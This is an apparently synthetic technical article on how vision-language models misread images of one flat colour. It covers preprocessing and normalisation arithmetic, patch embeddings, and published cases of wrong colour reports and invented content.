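# How vision-language models misread images of a single flat colour

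## Flat images and the encoders that read them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In openly documented designs, one network, the image encoder, turns the pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a second, the language model, writes an answer from those vectors and the question. People use these models to read receipts, describe photographs and operate computers from screenshots. Most research on their errors concerns crowded images, but they also misread images of a single flat colour.

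When a model is shown a plain red square, with the same red in every pixel, and asked "What does this image show?", a correct reply states only that the picture is red. A misreport is a wrong answer about such a picture, and it takes one of three forms. The reply may name the wrong colour, state that no image arrived and ask the user to attach one, or include invented content such as a sunset, a company logo or a line of text.

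The red square has a real counterpart in developer documentation. The first code sample in *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, pairs a one-pixel PNG with the prompt "Describe this image." The pixel is pure red. Another sample includes the red pixel and a pure blue one, with a question about how the two images differ.

### The route from pixels to answer

Ordinary software handles the picture first, mainly to bring it to a workable size. For its newer models, Anthropic shrinks an image until the long edge is at most 2,576 pixels and the whole image fits into 4,784 squares of 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI counts in squares of 32 by 32 pixels, and by default its GPT-6 Astra model takes an image at its original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. Resizing should not change a flat colour, because each pixel of the smaller picture is a weighted average of pixels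 in the larger one, and the average of identical values is that same value.

Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used Transformers library, lists the usual steps for preparing an image for an open model as conversion to red, green and blue values, then resizing, cropping to the centre, rescaling, normalisation and padding. Rescaling brings each pixel's three values from between 0 and 255 to between 0 and 1. Normalisation then subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation, so that typical values lie around zero.

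Most current encoders are based on the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It divides a picture of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches, each P by P pixels. A 224 by 224 picture gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, and one learned linear map, the patch embedding, turns those values into a token, the vector that represents the patch. The same map is used for every patch, so a flat image of this size produces the same vector 196 times. The encoder adds a positional encoding to mark where each patch lies in the picture. It also puts an extra token at the start of the sequence, whose final state serves as a summary of the whole picture.

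The tokens then pass through a stack of transformer layers, 24 of them in the model size that Dosovitskiy and colleagues called "Large". In each layer, self-attention gives each token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a small network then transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of overwriting it, so traces of the original colour and position can in principle reach the last layer. In *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024), Yang, Luo and colleagues stress that the positional signal, which is the same for every picture, mixes with the content and spreads through the whole network. In a flat image, only that signal distinguishes the patch tokens from one another before the first layer.

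A language model cannot use these tokens directly, because its word vectors come from different training and usually have a different length. A single matrix can be enough to convert them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach for LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, by computing H = W · Z. Z holds the encoder's patch vectors, W is a learned matrix, and H holds vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors.

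Many later designs also shorten the sequence at this point. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then averages the resulting vectors in blocks of sixteen, leaving 256 tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives these figures. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a small network to merge each 2 by 2 block of vectors into one. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a shortcut, DeepStack, which carries vectors from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. This could matter a good deal for flat images, because colour information that weakens in the encoder's last layers might still reach the language model from an earlier one.

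After the projection there is no special channel for sight. In Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, the image vectors sit in the language model's input "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer a₁, a₂, a₃ … is a product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(a₁ | image, question) × p(a₂ | image, question, a₁) × p(a₃ | image, question, a₁, a₂) × …

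The red of the square enters this product only through the image vectors. The wording of the question and the words already generated also enter it at every step, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the image will have much influence compared with them.

### What CLIP learns from captions

An encoder's training determines which facts about a picture survive in the vectors. The best-known encoder is the image half of CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on them. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, which for a picture is called the image embedding. At each training step, the encoders receive a batch of N pictures and their N captions,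 which form N × N possible pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each picture had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

This objective favours whatever helps to tell one caption from another. Redness helps to tell the caption of a red car from that of a blue one. The exact shade of an empty picture is useful only if somebody wrote a caption about it, which people seldom do because they mostly write captions to say what is in a picture. Radford and colleagues searched for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, a list that started from every word occurring at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. "Red" is easily common enough to be on that list, but a text containing it usually names a red thing.

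The open collections that came after CLIP's have the same bias. They rely on alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, argues that the alt text in one such collection, LAION-5B, reflects search engines and commerce more than human sight, citing the product name of a pair of heart-shaped sunglasses. Schuhmann explains in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (2021) that the makers of the earlier LAION-400M also used CLIP itself as a filter, dropping every pair whose image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3. A blank placeholder whose alt text names a handbag would probably fail that test. There are exceptions, though, such as the plain swatches that paint shops and stock-photo sites publish under the names of their colours. The scarcity of captioned flat images in training is inferred from how people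 build these collections rather than from a count.

Newer encoders keep the same basic approach. SigLIP, the encoder in Gemma 3, replaces CLIP's softmax objective, which scores each caption for an image relative to the others, with a sigmoid loss that scores each image-caption pair separately (summarised in *Firebolt-VL*, 2026). Variants of its successor, SigLIP 2, ranked highest in an October 2026 comparison, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

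Whether the encoder is trained further probably matters more for flat images than the choice of loss. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights fixed throughout LLaVA's training, so any colour information that CLIP had discarded remained lost. Alibaba's team trained only the merger at first and then the whole of Qwen3-VL, so the encoder could recover such information. But the team also used a model to rewrite the captions with more detail about object attributes, spatial layout and context, and a flat image has no objects or layout.

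### Flat, near-flat and missing images

In a flat image, every pixel has the same colour. In a near-flat image, the pixels differ slightly, as in a scan of a blank page, with its paper grain and sensor noise, or a white page with very faint text. The distinction matters because a near-flat image, unlike a flat one, may contain something worth reporting besides its colour.

When an image is missing, no image vectors enter the language model. A flat image takes up as many tokens as a photograph of the same size, which is 256 in Gemma 3. "No image was sent" is therefore the right answer when an upload failed, but false when the model received a red square. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the term "mirage", from Asadi and colleagues, for the opposite mistake of confidently answering a question about an image that nobody supplied.

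Researchers don't always keep flat images separate from missing ones. Many experiments need an estimate of the language prior, which is what a language model would answer from the question's wording alone. Some researchers get it by deleting the image and others by replacing it with a flat one. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) uses a grey square of 128 by 128 pixels with every channel set to 128, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses an all-black picture as its blank condition. The reason for using a flat image can be purely technical. The detection methods tested in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) need an image representation, which a text-only prompt doesn't provide.

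Strictly speaking, a flat image still provides evidence, although the substitution assumes it provides none. A grey square rules out a dog, and if the question is about colour, it supports the answer "grey". Even the array of zeros that Yang and colleagues fed to an encoder is equivalent to a flat image in the mean colour, if the zeros enter after normalisation. Results from such control conditions can therefore be relevant to flat images, but they measure the language prior cleanly only if the flat colour doesn't influence the model's answers.

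### Lost, unused or overridden

A flat RGB image can be described by its height, its width and three values, one each for red, green and blue. Gemma 3's input of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million values, but in a flat image they all repeat those three. With 256 levels per channel, the colour can be any of 256³ (about 16.8 million), so specifying it takes 24 bits. Flat images are an unusually clean test because they have no clutter, small print or odd camera angle, so a wrong colour in the answer must come from how those three values were handled between the image and the answer.

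The encoder may lose colour information, making its outputs for a red square and an orange one too alike for any later stage to tell apart. This loss can be partial, so the rough hue may survive when the exact shade does not.

Alternatively, the language model may receive the numbers but not use them. In that case, the vectors for red and orange differ, but the difference does not affect the answer. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors to test whether they contain a given fact) could still tell the two colours apart.

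Or the language prior may have overridden them. Suppose the wording of the question raises the model's internal score for "white" 3 points above its score for "red", and the image shifts the balance 2 points towards "red". The answer is still "white", even though the colour had an effect. Swapping the red square for a blue one distinguishes this case from the previous one. The probabilities of the possible answers stay the same if the model doesn't use the colour, but if the prior overrides it, they change by too little to alter the answer.

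*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a coarser division for images in general, in which either strong priors override the visual evidence or the perception module fails. Neither category clearly covers colour that the encoder keeps and the language model ignores. Nam, Moon and colleagues, in *VLM's Eye Examination* (2024), liken the encoder to the eyes and the language model to the brain, and ask which of the two causes differences in colour sensitivity.

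A misreport alone is not enough to identify its cause. Any of the explanations above could account for the answer "white" for a red square. A model may respond that no image arrived because the encoder lost the colour, or only because the language model treats a picture without objects like a missing one.

### Where flat images come from

Outside the laboratory, flat images mostly appear when something has gone wrong at an earlier step. A program that uses a vision-language model to operate a computer sends the model screenshots, and a screenshot taken before a page has drawn is plain white. If the operating system blocks the capture of protected video, the screenshot is plain black. Films fade to black between scenes and people cover camera lenses, so software that samples a frame every few seconds will sometimes pick an empty one. Two-sided scanners also return the blank backs of single-sided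 sheets, though these images are only nearly flat.

Padding puts flat regions into ordinary pictures as well. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, every image is padded on the right and bottom until both sides are multiples of 28 pixels. On the company's standard-resolution models, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot is shrunk to 1456 by 819 and then gains 21 rows at the bottom. The centre crop in Hugging Face's *Image Processor* pads images smaller than the crop size with zeros, which are black if the image hasn't yet been normalised.

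Anthropic's one-pixel red sample is the extreme case. It fills one of the 784 pixels in its only patch, and padding fills the rest. Anthropic also warns that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels. A developer who tries the sample as a first test and gets a strange answer would have to send a larger square to tell whether the flat colour, the tiny size or the padding caused it.

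## Recorded misreports of flat images, patterns and pages

Developers and researchers have published only a few answers from complete vision-language models to flat or nearly flat images. The clearest case comes from document transcription, where blank pages are common and the right answer is not in dispute.

### Text on blank pages

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes olmOCR, a family of open models that turn images of pages into plain text (optical character recognition, or OCR). While working on olmOCR 2, its developers noticed that the program feeding pages to the model during training had skipped every blank page. *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) reports that the model, which had never trained on a blank page, hallucinated when given one. The developers fixed the program and retrained the model.

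The model may have produced text for a white page because every page in training had text on it, so it had no example of a correct answer without any. The language model probably received vectors that differed from those of a printed page and wrote something anyway. A failure of the encoder seems unlikely, because a white page looks very different from a printed one.

Some of these pages may have been strictly flat images. A blank page in a digitally created PDF renders as pure white, whereas a scanned blank page is only near-flat. olmOCR handles both kinds of document, and the developers don't distinguish between them in their account of the bug.

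The repair made almost no difference on olmOCR-Bench, the developers' own benchmark. The scores are percentages of tests passed:

| Group of tests | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Old scans with mathematics | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Tables | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Old scans | 45.4 | 43.9 |
| Headers and footers | 94.2 | 95.1 |
| Multiple columns | 78.6 | 77.3 |
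| Long, tiny text | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| Base | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| Overall | 78.5 ± 1.1 | 78.5 ± 1.1 |

The overall score is the average of the eight groups' scores. Three groups rose by a combined 4.3 points and five fell by a combined 4.1, and retraining alone could produce changes like these.

The score hardly moved because none of the tests requires an empty answer to an empty page. Each test is a pass-or-fail check on one page, such as whether a certain phrase appears, a header or page number is left out, passages come in the right order, a table cell has the right neighbours, or a formula renders correctly. The last type checks for long repetitions and characters from the wrong language. A blank page has no phrase, table or formula to check, and a fluent invented paragraph in the right language would pass the last type of test.

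The developers later used the same kinds of test as the reward when they trained olmOCR 2 further with reinforcement learning. They generated 30,381 tests from 2,186 synthetic pages, about 14 per page, and a blank page would have yielded almost none. So the protection against invented text probably comes from the blank pages that the repaired program let through in ordinary training. olmOCR 2 also tries again with more random sampling when an answer runs on without ending, but this doesn't catch an invented paragraph that ends normally.

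Poznanski and colleagues don't report how often the model invented text before or after the repair. Their account is good evidence that the fault occurred and that the model's developers traced it to the training data, but it doesn't show how completely the repair worked.

The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines OCR as faithful transcription, in which visual evidence in the image must support every element of the output. By that definition, even a single page number in the output for a blank page is an error.

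Models also invent text where a page has marks on it but nothing readable. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran OCR programs and vision-language models on 175 microfilmed documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship. Their standard prompt told models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]", Spanish for illegible, where they could not read. In one example, most of the vision-language models they show produced plausible words for a badly damaged region with no recoverable text. Different models wrote different words for the same region, which Gardella and colleagues take as a sign that the words came from language priors. That seems right, since a faint trace of real text would have made the answers more alike.

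The scans are pure black and white with heavy noise, so the damaged region gave the encoder plenty of texture to process and was not even nearly flat. The example therefore concerns missing text rather than uniform colour, and it is a selected example, with no rate given. But it makes it less likely that the olmOCR bug was a quirk of one training program, because the models come from several developers. Such cases are also hard to see in the usual error measures. The best model got only 1.72 per cent of characters wrong on the median document, but its mean error was 11.17 per cent because it did very badly on a few documents.

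### The code of a single colour

Blank pages test whether a model can report that nothing is there, but not whether it gets the colour right. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring that on a larger scale. It tests 32 vision-language models on 11 tasks, from small open models with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash. In each of the 96 colour extraction questions, the model sees a program-generated image of a single colour and has to pick the colour's code from a list.

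A colour code specifies an exact colour in one of several notations. Pure red is (255, 0, 0) in RGB, #FF0000 in HEX and (0°, 100%, 100%) in HSV. HSV stands for hue, saturation and value, where value measures brightness. Some questions, for example, require the HSV code of the colour in the image.

Scores ranged from 18.8 per cent for a LLaVA-NeXT model with 7 billion parameters to 63.5 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision with 72 billion. ColorBench questions have three to six options, so random guessing would score between 17 and 33 per cent, and the weakest models did no better. GPT-4o scored 40.6 per cent and Gemini 2 Flash 52.1. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which Liang and colleagues tested separately, reached 57.2.

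The ranking of the models is less reliable than the general level of their scores. With 96 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ten points either way. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, with half a billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on this task by only four questions. Liang and colleagues also used GPT-4o's predictions when they removed poor questions, which may have raised or lowered its score.

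These scores don't measure how often the models got the colour of a flat image right. Somebody who sees an orange square perfectly well may not know its HSV code, so Liang and colleagues left this task out of their human comparison, and there is no human score to compare with the models'. A wrong option can also be close to the right one, so a model that picks it may have identified the hue and missed only the shade.

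In a second condition, Liang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, which helps to separate seeing a colour from translating it into an answer. GPT-4o's score rose from 40.6 to 55.2 per cent, a net gain of 14 questions. The pictures were the same, so if the gain is real, GPT-4o had received some colour information that it didn't use when it had to answer at once. Gemini 2 Flash gained only four questions, which could be chance. After reviewing the answers, Liang and colleagues concluded that most current models can't read off a colour value directly and need intermediate steps to approximate it.

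They also found that, across the models, colour extraction scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the size of the language model and 0.29 with the size of the encoder. Only the first was statistically significant. This is limited evidence that the encoder matters less, because most of the encoders had between 300 and 400 million parameters and so varied little in size.

Errors appear less serious when models are asked for a colour's name instead of its code. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers five models and 957 colour samples, using established methods for studying how people name colours. Some models keep mostly to basic terms, while others add words for lightness. Shown a series of blue strips, GLM-4.1V called very different shades "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue". These answers are coarse but correct, so they are not misreports.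 A model with a small colour vocabulary can name a square's colour correctly but still fail a user who needs the exact shade. The study's tests also suggest that the choice of language model changes the names independently of the visual processing.

### Black and white squares

In patterns of flat squares, the colours are as different from each other as they can be, and the difficulty for the model is instead working out where each one is.

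*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking on fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells, with between 10.7 and 41.8 per cent of the cells filled. Each grid had two versions, one with full stops for empty cells and hash signs for filled ones, and the other with white and black squares and no gridlines. The models received both versions only as images and had to transcribe them by eye, without running code.

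The main measure is the F1 score for filled cells. It combines precision P, the share of the cells reported as filled that really are, with recall R, the share of the filled cells that the model reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | F1 on characters | F1 on squares | Cells right on squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 73.3% |

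The scores in the last column are worse than they appear, because about 27 per cent of all cells were filled, so a reply that left every grid white would have had about 73 per cent of the cells right. Gemini matched that figure, and the other two fell below it. Claude reported an average of 45 filled cells per grid, where there were 60. Filling 45 cells at random would give an F1 score of roughly 23 per cent, not far below Claude's 29.6 per cent.

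Claude reported too few cells and put many of them in the wrong place. ChatGPT reported far too many on the dense grids and sometimes wrote rows of 16 or 17 cells. Gemini did best of the three on the sparsest grids, with an average F1 of 68.0 per cent, but on denser ones it repeated the same L-shaped pattern whatever the grid contained. Gemini's repeated pattern is the closest of these errors to the content that models sometimes invent for flat images, since it had no basis in the picture.

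Levental then tried intermediate versions of three of the grids. With small zeros and ones printed inside the squares, F1 was 79.6 per cent for Claude, 85.7 for Gemini and 51.1 for ChatGPT. Levental describes ChatGPT's score as worse than its result on plain squares, but his own figure for plain squares on those three grids is about 39, so the labels seem to have helped ChatGPT too, though less. He suggests that the models behave as if they had a precise way of reading recognisable characters and a much vaguer one for everything else.

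The exact numbers are less reliable because Levental ran each condition once, through the companies' websites, which may resize or compress pictures, and he reports the better of two Gemini runs. Still, a gap of 34 to 54 points in three model families is too large for those weaknesses to explain. The result is only indirect evidence about flat images. It shows that current models can lose track of plain regions even at maximum contrast, but no grid was a single colour, and none of the questions was about colour.

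In the thread *What happens when you ask LLMs what they see* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described sending several OpenAI models a black and white checkerboard. The user said its squares lined up exactly with the patches into which the models divide an image. GPT-4.1 correctly described a checkerboard. GPT-4.1 mini described a cartoon dog on one attempt and a person sitting cross-legged with a small plant on another. In three attempts, GPT-4.1 nano described a smiling cat, a person holding up a large star and a person at a computer. GPT-5 mini reported an almost entirely white picture with perhaps a faint grey smudge, and GPT-5 nano reported a completely black one and suggested uploading it again.

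All five invented scenes were in black and white. A model guessing without using the image would probably have mentioned other colours sometimes, so the answers seem to reflect the checkerboard's two colours but not its layout. GPT-5 mini kept only one of the two colours, and GPT-5 nano kept only the other.

The poster's explanation is that each patch was a single flat square, so the models had nothing to see in any of them. The post gives the grid as 16x16, which could mean patches of 16 by 16 pixels or a picture 16 patches wide and 16 high. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Images and vision*, the mini and nano models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the first reading doesn't fit.

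The forum post also gives the number of tokens in each prompt, which allows a rough check of the second reading. OpenAI multiplies the number of patches by 1.62 for GPT-4.1 mini and by 2.46 for GPT-4.1 nano, and the prompts came to 460 and 689 tokens. If n is the number of patches and t the number of text tokens, then, apart from rounding:

1.62n + t = 460

2.46n + t = 689

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.84n = 229, so n is about 272. That would fit a picture 16 patches wide and 17 high, or roughly 512 by 544 pixels. The counts for GPT-5 mini and nano also fit this size with the multipliers in the same guide. They don't fit with the different multipliers in the June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Images and vision*.

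So the poster may well have meant 16 patches to a side, in which case each 32-pixel square would have filled one patch. The explanation would still claim too much, because black and white patches would alternate across the picture, and the pattern would be available to any later layer that compared them. If the squares were 16 pixels wide instead, every patch would hold the same two black and two white squares, and the patch embedding would give the same vector everywhere, as it does for a flat image. The poster doesn't give the size of the squares, so the forum test can't show which case applies.

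GPT-4.1's correct answer is also inconclusive. Its prompt had only 103 tokens, but a high-detail image uses at least 255 on that model. It must have received the low-detail version, which uses 85 tokens and which OpenAI's June guide describes as a 512 by 512 pixel copy. The resizing may have shifted the squares off the patch borders, and GPT-4.1 is a larger model.

The obvious control would have been to shift the checkerboard by half a square and ask again. If GPT-4.1 mini had then recognised it, the alignment would be a serious suspect. Without that control, the thread is an informal record of seven wrong answers to an image whose exact size nobody has published. It also contains the only recorded reply here that treats a picture as a failed upload. (Its opening anecdote, in which a voice model described a user it had no picture of, concerns a missing image.)

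### Flat images and the models of 2026

There is no known systematic test of perfectly flat images on models released in 2026, though developers' bug trackers may well hold more cases. Experiments that use blank images as controls don't provide such a test. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* pairs a blank image with a caption of the original picture and measures how well detection methods still flag the caption's errors, not what a model would write about the blank image. Most methods got worse without the picture, but two kept most of their performance on older models such as LLaVA-1.5.

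The models in ColorBench date from April 2025 or earlier, and those in the forum test from 2025, so neither test is a good guide to the newest systems. The two 2026 studies that recorded wrong answers used grids and damaged documents.

| Input | System | Answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page, flat or near-flat | olmOCR before the repair | Invented text | Good for the fault and its cause, from the developers themselves; no rate |
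| Image of one colour, with a question about its code | 32 models tested by Liang and colleagues | Correct code in 18.8 to 63.5% of cases | Controlled, with 96 questions; older models; tests knowledge of codes as well as sight |
| Colour samples, with a request for a name | Five models in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* | Basic names, sometimes with "light" or "dark" | Systematic, with 957 samples; shows coarse naming, not misreports |
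| Grid of black and white squares | Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Thinking | Many cells in the wrong place; F1 of 28.7 to 39.2% | Controlled, but one trial per condition; indirect for flat images |
| Unreadable region of a noisy scan | Most vision-language models in an example from Gardella and colleagues | Plausible words | A published example without a rate; indirect for flat images |
| Checkerboard | GPT-4.1 | A checkerboard (correct) | Informal; one reply, at low detail |
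| Checkerboard | GPT-4.1 mini and nano | A dog, a cat and three people | Informal; five replies and no control |
| Checkerboard | GPT-5 mini and nano | Nearly blank and white; completely black, with advice to upload again | Informal; one reply from each |

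## What normalisation and patch embedding leave of a flat image

The recorded wrong answers come from complete systems, so they don't show which stage lost the colour. The first two stages, normalisation and patch embedding, can be analysed without an experiment because they are simple arithmetic. When every pixel is the same, that arithmetic reduces to one short formula that anyone can check against published code.

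### The first token

Let x_R, x_G and x_B be the red, green and blue values of a flat image, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a fixed mean m and standard deviation d for each channel, normalisation gives

z_R = (x_R − m_R) / d_R, and likewise for green and blue.

The patch embedding then cuts the image into patches and applies the same linear map to each. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this amounts to a single convolution whose kernel size and stride both equal the patch size. The encoder has a set of patch-sized filters, each with one weight per pixel and channel. Each filter multiplies its weights by the patch's corresponding values and adds up the products to give one entry of the patch's token.

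In a flat patch every red value is z_R, so a filter's red products add up to z_R times the sum of its red weights. Let the vector w_R hold these sums for all the filters, and let w_G and w_B do the same for green and blue. Some encoders also add a constant vector b, the bias. The result is

e = z_R w_R + z_G w_G + z_B w_B + b

Every patch of a flat image gets the same embedding, e. In CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, a patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values and a token has 1,024 entries, but across all flat images e can vary in at most three dimensions.

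If w_R, w_G and w_B are linearly independent, the equation has only one solution for z, so e still determines the exact shade. If training had made the three vectors equal, e would depend only on the sum z_R + z_G + z_B, and some reds would become identical to some greens. The architecture allows either outcome, but anyone with a model's weights can check by summing the filter weights for each colour channel.

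The formula also shows that the patch embedding would lose a flat patch's colour entirely only if the weights of every filter cancelled in every channel. The user who tested the checkerboard on OpenAI's forum argued that the models had nothing to see in such a patch, but this is true only of filters that respond solely to edges, whose positive and negative weights cancel to give zero.

Where an encoder adds its positional encoding at the input, as in the equations that Yang and colleagues give, the token of patch i is

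t_i = e + p_i

where p_i depends on the position alone. Subtracting the tokens of a red image from those of a blue one removes p_i and leaves the same difference at every patch, so CLIP's ViT-L/14 receives 256 copies of the colour. Some newer encoders apply position inside the attention step instead, and the patch tokens of a flat image are then identical when they enter the first layer.

### The colour that becomes zero

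A copy of OpenAI's loading code on Hugging Face has the constants for CLIP. The means for red, green and blue are 0.4815, 0.4578 and 0.4082, and the standard deviations are 0.2686, 0.2613 and 0.2758. OpenCLIP's *image preprocessing*, the documentation of an open reimplementation, lists the same values. For pure red, with x = (1, 0, 0), they give

z_R = (1 − 0.4815) / 0.2686 = 1.93

z_G = (0 − 0.4578) / 0.2613 = −1.75

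z_B = (0 − 0.4082) / 0.2758 = −1.48

The red square therefore enters the patch embedding with a strong value in each channel.

On a scale from 0 to 255, CLIP's three means are 122.77, 116.75 and 104.09. The nearest colour that an ordinary image file can store is (123, 117, 104), a warm grey, which normalises to about (0.003, 0.004, −0.001). That vector is about 1/570 as long as the one for pure red.

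The encoder's input then depends on the bias. The patch convolution is set to "bias=False" in the copy of OpenAI's model code included in imaginAIry, an open image-generation program, and in the version of CLIP in MMSelfSup, a library for training vision models. So b is absent, e is almost zero, and the tokens of a warm grey square contain almost only position information.

The collapse isn't quite exact, because no stored colour matches the means exactly, but rounding may remove the remaining difference. OpenAI's code converts most of the weights to 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant decimal digits, so adding a very small e to a larger p_i can leave many entries unchanged.

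An encoder could still learn to recognise the warm grey that normalises to zero. Red, white and black all lie far from zero, so a token containing only position information could indicate warm grey. But the encoder could confuse this grey with other inputs that are also zero. For example, padding added after normalisation is the same warm grey to CLIP, although a programmer might assume it is black.

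SigLIP uses simpler constants. Hugging Face's *siglip2-base-patch32-256 / preprocessor_config.json*, a settings file for a SigLIP 2 model, gives 0.5 for every mean and standard deviation, as does Hugging Face's file for the original SigLIP. Normalisation then reduces to z = 2x − 1. Pure red becomes (1, −1, −1), and a neutral grey of 127.5 in each channel becomes zero. Image files store whole numbers, so the nearest greys are 127 and 128, which become about −0.004 and +0.004.

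Alibaba's models use this scale too. Hugging Face's *preprocessor config* for a Qwen3-VL model sets every mean and standard deviation to 0.5, and MaxText, a library for training large models, applies the same rule to Qwen3-Omni with a mean and standard deviation of 127.5. The Qwen3-VL file also sets a "temporal patch size" of 2, because the filters span two video frames. If the software repeats a still picture to fill both frames, the formula changes only in that w_R, w_G and w_B are sums over both.

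Unlike CLIP, SigLIP has a patch bias. A copy of its code on Hugging Face leaves the convolution's bias at the default, which is on, and EasyDeL, a training library, lists a patch bias among SigLIP's parameters. A mid-grey square therefore gives e ≈ b instead of e ≈ 0. This makes little practical difference, because the bias is the same for every image and could be moved into the positional vectors without changing any output. The pixels of a mid-grey square contribute as little to SigLIP's patch embeddings as those of a warm grey square do to CLIP's.

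This matters for experiments that use a grey square as a stand-in for no image. *When Visual Signals Mislead* uses a square with 128 in every channel as its control. Normalising that square with SigLIP's constants gives almost zero, while CLIP's constants give (0.08, 0.17, 0.34), which is small but not zero.

### Subtracting the image's own mean

Normalisation preserves the colour of a flat image in all the encoders above, because their constants are fixed in advance. Multiplying z by d and adding m restores the original colour. Subtracting the mean explains misreports only where software computes that mean from the image itself, which leaves a flat image with zero at every pixel.

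TensorFlow's *tf.image.per_image_standardization* subtracts the mean of all values in the image, taken across pixels and channels together, and divides by their standard deviation. For a flat image, the mean is (x_R + x_G + x_B) / 3, and the standard deviation depends only on how far apart the three channel values are. In a neutral grey the three values are equal, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, and 0/0 is undefined. To prevent this, the function never divides by less than 1/√N, where N is the number of values in the image. Every neutral grey, from black to white, therefore comes out as zeros.

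Other flat colours keep their hue but lose their lightness and saturation. Multiplying all three channel values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the normalised result, so pure red, dark red and pink (255, 128, 128) all become about (1.41, −0.71, −0.71).

Colours close to grey are the exception, because the lower limit on the divisor affects them. For a 224 by 224 image with values between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.0026. A grey of (128, 128, 129) has a standard deviation of 0.0018, so it becomes about (−0.51, −0.51, 1.01). A one-level difference in blue, which nobody could see, comes out more than two thirds as strong as pure blue.

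Per-channel standardisation subtracts each channel's own mean and divides by its standard deviation. In a flat image every value equals that mean, so whatever the colour, every value becomes zero, or 0/0 if the software has no safeguard. Undefined values are worse than zeros because attention spreads them to every token.

| Flat colour | CLIP's constants | SigLIP's constants | Whole-image standardisation | Per-channel standardisation |
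|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red (255, 0, 0) | (1.93, −1.75, −1.48) | (1, −1, −1) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Dark red (128, 0, 0) | (0.08, −1.75, −1.48) | (0.00, −1, −1) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0, 0) |
| White (255, 255, 255) | (1.93, 2.07, 2.15) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Black (0, 0, 0) | (−1.79, −1.75, −1.48) | (−1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Mid-grey (128, 128, 128) | (0.08, 0.17, 0.34) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
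| Warm grey (123, 117, 104) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (−0.04, −0.08, −0.18) | (1.05, 0.29, −1.35) | (0, 0, 0) |

The values for the last two methods assume a safeguard against division by zero.

The same loss can happen inside a network. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) describes instance normalisation, which computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ over all positions, separately for each channel and each image. It then returns γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned. A small constant inside σ prevents division by zero. In a uniform channel, x equals μ at every position, so the output is β whatever the channel's original value was.

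*Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with networks that generate landscapes from a map of labels such as "sky" and "grass". When a map has one label throughout, the first convolution gives a uniform output whose value depends on the label, but instance normalisation then turns that output into zeros. An existing generator, pix2pixHD, produced identical pictures from two different uniform maps. Park and colleagues' design, which doesn't normalise the map, produced plausible textures. The arithmetic is the same for a flat photograph, although these networks generate images from label maps instead of interpreting photographs.

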